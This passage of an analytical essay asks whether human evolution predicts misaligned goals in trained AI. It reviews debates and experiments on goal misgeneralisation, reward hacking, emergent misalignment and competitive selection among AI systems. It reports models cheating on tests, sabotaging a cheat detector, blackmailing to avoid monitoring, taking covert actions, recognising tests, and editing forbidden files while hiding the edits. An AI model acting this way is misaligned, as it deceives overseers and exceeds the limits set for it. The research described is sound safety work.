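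He suggests that culture may be a second evolutionary process, which copies ideas instead of genes. It could begin abruptly once ideas spread from brain to brain faster than people forget them. To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagines a world where repeating a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Our ancestors might have been able to copy strings of that length for a very long time before anyone happened to find the right one. If the human jump was like that, AI systems that exchange ideas might also find something that sets off rapid progress, with little warning.

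Chimpanzee archaeology supports part of each account. In 2007 Julio Mercader and colleagues reported that chimpanzees in the Ivory Coast used stones to crack nuts 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees in the same forest still do. So death does not wipe out everything other animals learn, contrary to Pope's simple version. But the technique has improved little, if at all, in the more than 150 chimpanzee generations since. Humans are unusual in building on what they inherit, and scientists still disagree about what made that possible.

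Kulveit also disputes that AI developers have already removed the human bottleneck. A chatbot usually loses what you taught it when you open a new conversation, unless a separate memory or later training preserves it. This is similar to how an animal's learning is lost when it dies. How much progress developers could gain by fixing this depends on how much useful knowledge AI systems acquire while people use them, and the gain could be far smaller than a factor of a billion.

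Pope's argument therefore seriously weakens the inference about speed. We can't infer the size or abruptness of an AI jump from human history, because the human jump may have had causes that AI development lacks. But Pope goes too far when he says that evolution provides *no* evidence, because that claim requires us to be sure of those causes.

His prediction that good behaviour will survive a jump in ability is also weaker. He lists eight methods for making AI systems behave well and eleven recent advances in ability, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. His main exception is methods that depend on a network's internal structure. This is only a prediction about the 88 combinations, which he recommends testing. Human researchers also made these advances, so the advances are weak evidence about changes that a much more capable AI might make.

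### What breeders get

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding animals, because developers choose the data a network learns from and the behaviour they reward. Its main example is dogs. People bred dogs partly for how they behave around humans, and dogs differ from wolves in ways that fit this, such as responding more calmly to stress. In this comparison, what matters is how well dogs suit people, not whether they maximise their inclusive fitness.

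In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-documented attempt to breed an animal for friendliness, using silver foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and later took over the experiment, described the results in 1999. The researchers offered each pup food while trying to stroke and handle it, and let only the tamest breed, about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. They kept the foxes in cages and did not train them, so that any change in tameness would be mainly genetic. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the researchers. The share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations.

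A breeder who measures a behaviour and selects strongly for it can change it greatly within a human lifetime. Belyaev's team also bred a line of foxes for aggression, and those foxes became fiercer. Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, which many biologists took for side effects of selection for tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues later traced the founders to Canadian fur farms that had been breeding foxes for decades, and argued that several of these traits were present before Belyaev began. The effect on tameness is much better established than the side effects.

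Dogs show what breeding achieves over a much longer time and in more varied conditions. Very few seriously attack people, but they are not perfectly reliable. Julie Gilchrist and colleagues estimated from a telephone survey that dogs bit about 4.5 million people a year in the United States between 2001 and 2003, roughly one bite for every fourteen dogs. About four-fifths of the bites needed no medical attention. Breed is also a poor guide to an individual dog's behaviour. In 2022 Kathleen Morrill and colleagues estimated from a survey of more than 18,000 dogs that breed accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

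Breeders get the trait they measure, which may not be the trait they want, as with the bullying hens and the cannibal beetles. Belyaev's test measured how a fox responded to a hand. A fox could not work out that it was being tested and act tame so that it could breed, but a capable AI system might do something similar.

The selective-breeding post concedes that a superintelligent dog might love having an owner and still not want the future that people want. It might create better owners, who would play with it more and never leave for work, and then neglect, alter or even kill the humans they replaced. The post adds that breeders who made dogs smarter slowly would have time to correct the dogs' goals. This reassurance depends on gradual progress, so the argument about goals again depends on the one about speed.

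Selective breeding weakens the strong version of the inference about goals, which assumes that engineers cannot choose data and rewards that keep a system's goals close to the intended ones. People have bred both wolves and foxes into animals that mostly like humans, without understanding their brains. Gradient descent should allow finer control than breeding, because it does not have to wait for useful mutations. But neither dogs nor foxes became more capable than their breeders, so they provide no evidence about whether friendliness would survive that change.

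### Can a system pursue an aim because it understands it?

Selection was also limited because our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness and so could not desire it. Pope compares selection's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you don't know where the airport is and can change only the shape of the fuselage before take-off. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, pointed out in 2022 that even a familiar concept such as death is hard for genes to use. Each brain learns the concept for itself, so no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

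A language model, by contrast, has processed millions of pages about what people want before its developers start to reward particular answers. It can explain inclusive fitness, describe a good friend and summarise its developers' instructions. The network therefore already partly represents the target, and later training can strengthen the link between that representation and the model's behaviour.

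One critic of Pope replied that ancestral humans did have related concepts, such as having many descendants or a powerful family, and that some people still value these things. Pope agrees that people are more likely to value them than inclusive fitness itself. If so, the reply partly supports him, because people's desires came closer to aiming at reproduction where they had the relevant concepts.

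An agent can understand an aim without adopting it. Biology students learn what natural selection favoured without starting to pursue it, and Yudkowsky and others expect a superintelligence to treat its makers' wishes the same way. But the students learned the concept as adults, and nobody rewarded them for acting on it. By contrast, developers can reward a language model many thousands of times during training for behaviour that fits their wishes.

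The result then depends on which concept the rewards favour. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and its graders are mistaken about 20 of them. A model that always gives the true answer earns 980 rewards, while one that always predicts what the graders believe earns 1,000. A model that understands people well could use either strategy. Similarly, a chatbot supporting someone in distress may recognise a delusion and gently question it, or it may agree with the delusion because training also rewarded it for pleasing users.

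Pope thinks developers can directly penalise an AI system for pursuing the wrong thing. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he notes that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so natural selection could not act against a craving for it. But developers have to notice a problem or imagine it in advance before they can penalise it, which is easy for ice cream and hard for options that only a far more capable system could invent.

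One explanation of why selection failed to produce minds that pursue fitness is that those minds had no concept of fitness. This explanation does not apply to a model that already has suitable concepts, so the human example is weaker evidence about AI training. However, having these concepts does not establish that training will select the right one. The inference about understanding is less affected, because engineers who know that a model represents their aims may still be unable to tell whether those aims guide its actions.

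### Learning within a human lifetime

If evolution is a poor comparison for AI training, one person's learning may be a better one, and Pope and Turner both prefer it. A brain adjusts its connections in response to errors and rewards, much as gradient descent adjusts parameters, and these adjustments directly affect behaviour. On this view, people like ice cream because they ate some and found it rewarding, rather than because of a failure in natural selection.

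The two comparisons also differ in how useful they have been to engineers. Research on the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which recognise patterns in images, and work on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, inspired a way for networks to learn repeatedly from stored experiences. One LessWrong writer could think of no comparable advance in neural networks that came from evolution. Another listed parallels between the two. For example, bacteria that resist antibiotics often lose out to ordinary bacteria when no antibiotic is present, and networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs often do worse on normal ones. The first writer objected that such parallels are easy to find after the fact.

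*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* uses lifetime learning to argue that "you do get what you train for". A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to charge interest on loans will very probably think so too. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a LessWrong response, replies that people have extramarital sex even in societies that condemn it. Similarly, medieval merchants in Europe grew up with a religious ban on interest, but many charged it anyway and hid it in the exchange rates of bills payable in another currency. Upbringing is a better predictor of what people will say is wrong than of what they will do when they can gain by breaking the rule.

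Turner used the lifetime comparison to question another common prediction, that a system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but it has no reason to seize the button unless it already values them, and so far training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish. Likewise, someone who knows that heroin would feel wonderful may refuse it because they already care about their family and job.

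Turner's argument suggests that trained systems are less likely to pursue reward by default, but not that they will pursue what their developers want. The robot might value clean floors, full bins, or merely the act of dropping things. His claim also has limits, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward if a system has them and they help it score well.

Turner's argument changes what we should learn from the fact that humans do not pursue fitness. Developers usually want a system to write working programs or give honest advice, and they use reward as a means to that, not as something the system should pursue above all else. A difference between a system's goal and its training objective may therefore be harmless or even welcome. The dangerous difference is between the system's goal and what people wanted, and human evolution offers no direct counterpart to it because natural selection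 has no intentions.

Byrnes accepts that lifetime learning is the better comparison but still expects surprises. He imagines replacing evolution with a designer called Ev, who lives on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to create humans with high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate rewards that make injury painful, sweet food pleasant when they are hungry, and exploring interesting. She tests the design on the savannah, adjusts it until it works, and then leaves it alone.

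When Ev looks at people today, she finds that some are afraid to walk under ladders, some take drugs to suppress the appetite she designed, and some satisfy their curiosity by exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Each reward had a sensible purpose, but she could not have predicted these results in any detail. In Byrnes's version, Ev corresponds to the programmers, a human lifetime to AI training, and an adult human to a trained system. Her 100,000 years away correspond to a time when AI systems act and invent things without people approving the details.

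This version avoids Pope's objection about two levels, since a designer has replaced natural selection and the learning takes place within each lifetime. It is also a more suitable example for the inference about goals. But Ev never returns to correct her design, and she works only with fairly crude innate rewards, whereas developers of current language models can inspect the results, change the rewards and train again. Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn more like brains and eventually act with little supervision. His story is a good warning about those systems but weaker evidence about chatbots that developers revise every few months.

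### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book thought it relied on evolution because it lacked evidence about AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the chapter on goals has a dialogue between aliens and a story about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real networks. The book's online supplement does list examples of AI behaviour, including models that, in test scenarios, blackmailed people or chose to let someone die, a model that cheated on programming tasks, and chatbots that flattered users or encouraged their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think such behaviour is what to expect from systems with alien drives.

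The Mechanize founders reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all recognisably human behaviours, and that most conversations with chatbots contain none of them. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour by arguing that training would produce it whatever a system's motives were. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

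The biscuit example leaves out that we know a great deal about why colleagues bring biscuits, and that they do not usually go through thousands of rounds of training that reward them for seeming generous. Friendly behaviour from a language model is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than the same behaviour from a person, but it is still some evidence, especially in situations unlike those in training. The complaint would be fair against a theory under which every failure counted as support and no success counted as evidence against it.

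*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* offers two better replies. First, human-like drives need not be safe, since ordinary human drives have also led to genocide. Second, no AI system known at the time could have survived on its own or taken over, so the absence of attempts told us little about what more capable systems would do. It also mentions several chatbots' odd fascination with spirals, which is hard to describe as a human drive. But it doesn't really answer the objection that selection acts on a genome while gradient descent adjusts every parameter.

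In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review, Collier concentrates on other differences. She argues that developers train language models on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, so there is less reason to expect alien goals from them than from a mind built from nothing. Even when models have misbehaved, their motives have been understandable. For example, Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved like a jealous lover and tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky already expected uncontrollable AI values in 2006, when he assumed that engineers would write an AI's program by hand. She therefore doubts that his conclusion depends on AI systems being "grown".

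Like Kraus, she objects mainly that the book barely argues for a sudden jump in ability from the systems we can study to the first one able to defeat humanity. If ability rises gradually, it no longer follows that engineers have only one chance. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast rise.

Max Harms, a researcher at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, defends him in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares the situation to deflecting an approaching asteroid, where earlier space missions may have taught us a lot but we still get only one attempt. Similarly, engineers might learn from many weak systems and then fail with the first that is strong enough to win. Harms also points out that a continuous rise can be fast. He quotes Yudkowsky's more specific worry that a system's goals may be roughly right for situations in training, while the outcome that best satisfies them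 is far outside training and very different from what anyone hoped.

Collier replied that Harms had built the conclusion into his definitions. A superintelligence "capable of taking over the world" can do so by definition, but a system could exceed human experts at many things and still be unable to take over, because tasks such as making new biological weapons may require slow experiments. The outcome with such a system would depend on how people and other AI systems responded. She also stressed that the book claims extinction is certain. She would accept that the risk is unacceptably high, but she said that arguing safety methods might fail is not enough to show that they are certain to fail.

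Collier is right about the claim of certainty. Harms shows that a gradual rise does not make people safe, since they may ignore warnings or learn the wrong lessons from weaker systems, but he does not show that they will. Without a sharp break, the outcome depends on how much people can learn about stronger systems from the behaviour of weaker ones. Human evolution cannot settle that, because nobody was studying the early results of selection and trying different approaches.

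## What do experiments on trained models show?

Researchers can test several steps of the argument from evolution on existing systems, although *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* treats the argument as untestable. If a trained system can acquire a proxy goal, as humans did, researchers should be able to build one that earns full reward in training and competently pursues something else when conditions change. That would support the weak reading, that a system's goal can differ from its training objective. The strong reading, that we should expect a catastrophic difference by default, also implies that differences should be hard to predict and should survive engineers' attempts to remove them.

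### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the monsters and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

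The researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They themselves compare it to human evolution.

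Closer study showed that two parts of the agent had learned different proxies for the coin. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept moving right in all 114 trials, away from where the critic's estimates were highest.

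Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin affected an agent's behaviour in the game *CoinRun*. The conventionally trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a program that moved right with random jumps collected it in 55.50 per cent, so most of the coins the agent collected were in its path.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A. Every training example is accurate, but the model learns to favour answers for their position rather than their content.

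These experiments establish the weak reading, at least for small systems and simple tasks. They don't show how often such failures occur in practice, because the researchers deliberately built training sets that could not distinguish the two goals.

### How much variety prevents the mistake?

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. The analogous case would be jewel beetles that evolved among a few beer bottles and so did not later mistake them for females.

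*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains when training has too few examples that distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner of the maze in 99 per cent of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns at least 0.99 on average, while a perfect mouse earns 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce a mouse that has learned to run to the corner instead of finding the cheese. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training taught the intended goal only when unusual levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in two of three games, and about 1 per cent in the third.

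Their remedy uses regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the score the agent achieved. For the mouse that heads for the corner, regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is somewhere the mouse never goes. A second program looks for levels with high regret and trains the mouse on them, so the rare levels become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot fail badly through goal misgeneralisation on any mix of the available levels. In practice, the best version of the method worked even when only one level in 100,000 was unusual, but it was given the best possible score on each level. In a game with keys and chests, a version that had to estimate that score did worse than ordinary training.

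The proof also assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels and that the program can find or create them. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards in the new levels. Their agent looked at 50 levels with moved coins, formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward before, and asked a person to pick one. That single answer made a large difference, and the agent then collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. They claim in the paper's title to have solved the problem, which overstates the result because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method is also proprietary.

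These results count against the strong reading when engineers can produce the situations that matter in advance. They are much less useful for situations that only a far more capable system could bring about. Pope's proposal to penalise unwanted goals has the same limit.

### Can we predict which goal a system will learn?

Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, describe the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict". Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far prediction is possible in a very simple setting. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects,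 and recorded which object it went to.

The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For instance, an agent that chooses crosses over rings 73 per cent of the time, and rings over diamonds equally often, should choose crosses over diamonds 88 per cent of the time. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

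The preferences also depended systematically on the agents' training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents kept some preference for features that had earned reward in the first, even when those features no longer did. An agent that already valued one feature of its new target also learned less about the others. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with different preferences. Brown and Young built a model with a few parameters that predicted much of this from the training sequence alone.

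Predicting an agent's goal still requires knowing more than its reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape for that agent. The experiments weaken the claim that learned goals are unpredictable in principle, but a language model could learn to value far more features than an object's colour and shape. The persistence of early preferences may matter more for language models, because developers train them in several stages and hope that the last ones will determine how they behave.

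### Selection finds the loophole

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but engineers often choose a bad one. Researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures learned this decades ago. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories from their field, including these:

| What the researchers rewarded | What evolved |
|---|---|
| A simulated creature's average speed over ten seconds | Tall, stiff creatures that fell over |
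| How high the creature's lowest block rose from the ground | A creature on a long pole that flipped upside down |
| A sorting program whose output was in the right order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Output that closely matched stored answers | A program that deleted the stored answers, which gave every program a perfect score |

In all four cases, selection produced exactly what the researchers had measured. These cases are good evidence that it is hard to write down what we want, but they aren't examples of inner misalignment. The falling creature, for example, could reach a high speed without having a goal of its own.

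Another of the stories is closer to CoinRun. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, Jeff Clune and a colleague wanted networks that could learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. The best networks ignored the food almost entirely, because the experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second item. Putting the items in random order fixed the problem, much as moving some of the coins did in CoinRun.

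The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognise the test by its unchanging inputs and to stop copying themselves during it. When Ofria gave the test the same varied inputs as the normal environment, programs evolved that used their speed-raising tricks only some of the time. A program that used them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could copy itself quickly afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking the copying speed of each lineage in the normal environment.

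Ofria's programs show that selection can produce behaviour similar to deceptive alignment in programs that have no plans and don't know anyone is testing them. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, described deceptive alignment as the work of a system that understands its training. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence when the same test also decides what survives.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because the stories were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection goes wrong. In most of the stories, the researchers noticed the problem quickly and fixed it.

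### Bad habits that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, although nobody had designed the training data to cause this. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

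*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second result means that insecure code alone can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that in human writing, people who secretly plant flaws in other people's software also tend to be malicious in other ways, so training on one kind of malice strengthened the others. In terms of the Price equation, selection on one trait changed other traits that vary with it.

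Anthropic then looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that they had taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks, where those tricks worked. When the model learned to cheat, it behaved worse on every test of misalignment they used. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about how to hide its aims. When asked to help with the code for their research, it tried in 12 per cent of cases to sabotage a tool for detecting cheats, although training had never rewarded sabotage.

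A small change to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable, reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, though the model still cheated nearly all the time. This method, called inoculation prompting, seems to work because cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character, just as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar. Natural selection has no equivalent of instructions that explain what a behaviour means, so the example of human evolution could not have suggested this remedy.

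Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave 103 programming problems to Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The tests were deliberately wrong, so honest solutions failed, and the instructions hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to frame an innocent colleague or blackmail someone to avoid being monitored. With inoculation prompts, their scores were very similar to those of models that had never cheated.

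Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, used other open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and saw no measurable benefit from inoculation. Average misalignment was even highest with an instruction to cheat. But in a discussion of the results, Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates of misconduct on most tests and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that cheating need not lead to severe misconduct, so the spread seen in some models and conditions isn't inevitable.

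### When the remedy hides the problem

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before the training that taught it to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model appeared to accept this. It spoke well of cheating, defended its view in debate and approved of its own cheating answers. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the runs with them would have the four highest scores only once in 126 times.

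Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct instead of replacing it. Documents that linked cheating to new ethical opinions did have the intended effect, so the method can add an association more easily than remove one. A model's stated beliefs can be a poor predictor of how further training will affect it.

Other remedies can hide a fault from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful conversation. When 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 25 per cent when the instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code. With 20 per cent insecure code, the rate for answers in that form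 was still 22.3 per cent. A model trained on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes behaved well except when a prompt mentioned the sea. It gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when asked what to do about being bored on a fishing trip, and none when asked the same question about a road trip.

Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour didn't remove this conditional misalignment, and some remained with inoculation prompts too. Even training on insecure code meant for teaching, which had seemed harmless in the original study, led GPT-4.1 to misbehave when a question resembled the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues found lower but non-zero rates when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, as it would in much of developers' real training.

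Emergent misalignment supports more than the weak reading, because a narrow fault in training led to broad and serious misconduct that no one had rewarded. It also counts against the idea that the result must be alien or beyond control, since the misconduct was recognisably human and a sentence of context could prevent much of it. The findings on hidden triggers are the most worrying for developers, who may believe they have removed a bad tendency when they have only made it rarer.

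### Networks that search

None of these experiments shows that the systems were inner optimisers, which by the 2019 definition search for plans that serve an internal objective. An agent that always moves right may not search at all, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate that their agents do.

The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the game without building any planning procedure into it. The network solved more puzzles when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move.

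Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later found that such a network sometimes walks in circles before a difficult decision, which gives it more time to compute. They could read its future moves from its internal activity, and altering that activity changed its moves accordingly. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues showed that a network of the same kind forms plans for its boxes and revises plans that run into obstacles. Taufeeque's group also traced part of the mechanism. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones.

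The Sokoban network comes close to meeting the 2019 definition, because it compares possible plans and the strength of a path serves as a kind of score. But it handles each box separately, and the researchers did not find a single objective that they could read out or replace. As far as anyone could tell, its goal was also the one its training rewarded. The CoinRun experiments found a wrong goal but did not show search, so neither set of experiments showed both in the same network.

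Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn another form of optimisation. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that small transformers trained to continue number patterns can carry out gradient descent while producing a single answer. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict what goes with 3. If the first guess is that the output is 0 times the input, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the multiplier to 1 and the answer to 3. A second step changes them to 1.5 and 4.5, and further steps approach the correct answer, 6. A transformer's layers can do these calculations one after another while its own parameters stay fixed. This is optimisation inside a trained network, but it has the same objective as the training, which is to predict well.

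Large language models show at least some planning. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhymed verse, often had candidate rhyme words active internally before it began a line. When researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the model wrote a different line that led to a suitable ending. This is evidence that the model plans a few words ahead, but not that it has a lasting goal. Training can evidently produce search, so the inference about goals concerns a kind of system that can exist. But a model's conduct can be worrying even if nobody has found a search procedure in it, since the models that sabotaged code did so whether or not they met the definition.

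### What developers report about their models

Developers also test models they release or plan to release. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as lying about a task or secretly breaking a rule, in 13 per cent of trials. Training it to reason about written rules against deception reduced the rate to 0.4 per cent. The improvement carried over to situations that the training hadn't included, which is evidence against a large and persistent gap between the model's behaviour and what its developers wanted. But the model also became more likely to remark that it was probably in a test, and this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

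In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released on nearly every available measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. A more capable model gets harder tasks and more freedom, so its rare failures can do more harm. Early versions had sometimes used forbidden means to finish a task. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's history. Anthropic interpreted the worst incidents as attempts to complete the user's task by unacceptable means, not as the pursuit of an unrelated hidden goal.

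That pattern fits the weak reading well. Training rewards finishing tasks, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to finishing and too little to the limits its users had set. The pattern fits less well with a mind whose aims are unrelated to people's. However, this evidence comes from a developer's assessment of its own model, so it is not independent.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and corrected them in later versions. The improvement in following instructions is good evidence against the claim that engineers can't shape a system's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about goals, because GPT-1 could hardly follow instructions and much of what improved was ability. Correcting problems this way also depends on noticing them. Dubiński's models passed the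 standard tests, and Ofria's programs passed a test by recognising it, so a developer who relies on a passed test needs some reason to think that the model would have behaved the same way if nobody had been checking.

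## Can natural selection act on AI systems themselves?

If AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, natural selection could help determine which systems exist in the future, as well as serving as an analogy for their training.

### Models as a population

A trained model is a file of parameters, and a company can copy it exactly onto thousands of machines. Selection has no effect on identical copies, so only the different versions of a model and the families they form could evolve. Versions vary because developers change the training data or method, or adapt an existing model for a new purpose. A new version inherits much from an older one if developers start from the older one's parameters, reuse its data or train the new version on its answers, a method called distillation. Versions also spread at different rates, because they compete for computing power, money and attention, as Lo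 and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg looked for inheritance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Judging by the models' published descriptions, models in the same family resembled each other more than they resembled other models. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its offspring. Developers adapting a model for similar purposes would produce that pattern, but random mutations would not.

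AI models therefore meet the conditions, at least loosely. But birds determined which moths spread, while people choose which models to copy, and writers on AI disagree about how much this difference matters.

### Will competition make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, doubts that human choice will protect us. His argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

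1. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Companies and armed forces compete, so they adopt the systems that give them an advantage and let those systems act with less and less supervision.
3. The systems that spread will tend to be good at gaining power, if necessary by deceiving people.
4. Systems that put their own survival first will tend to outlast systems that make sacrifices for humans.

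Companies may hand decisions to AI even if nobody wants that outcome, because a company that refuses may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. Competition therefore acts on the companies as well as on their products.

Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine* that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. They use Godfrey-Smith's scale, which runs from populations that barely meet the conditions for selection to typical ones, where selection can build complex adaptations. A population is more typical if offspring closely resemble their parents, if small changes make small differences to fitness, and if success depends on an individual's own features rather than its circumstances. AI models meet the first condition well because files copy almost perfectly, but they meet the last less well because a mediocre model can spread if its maker already has millions of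 customers. Boudry and Friederich add that selection becomes less typical as intelligent planners direct more of it.

According to an essay on the website Human Progress, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Animals that escape this control are feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, a summary of a talk, Boudry says that developers can select for helpfulness and against aggression, so AI systems are unlikely to become selfish even in a highly competitive race. But he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

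The domestication argument shows that selection need not favour selfishness while people do the selecting, but people may still select for harmful traits. The Human Progress essay mentions dogs bred to attack other animals, and an army might likewise want an aggressive AI system. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, partly because the company had begun using their thumbs-up ratings in training. It withdrew the version within days. Competition for users had favoured a bad trait, as Hendrycks would expect, but the company then removed it, which fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeders. It acted quickly because the flattery was obvious and embarrassing. A trait that harms people but earns its developer money could last much longer.

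### Breeders and ecosystems

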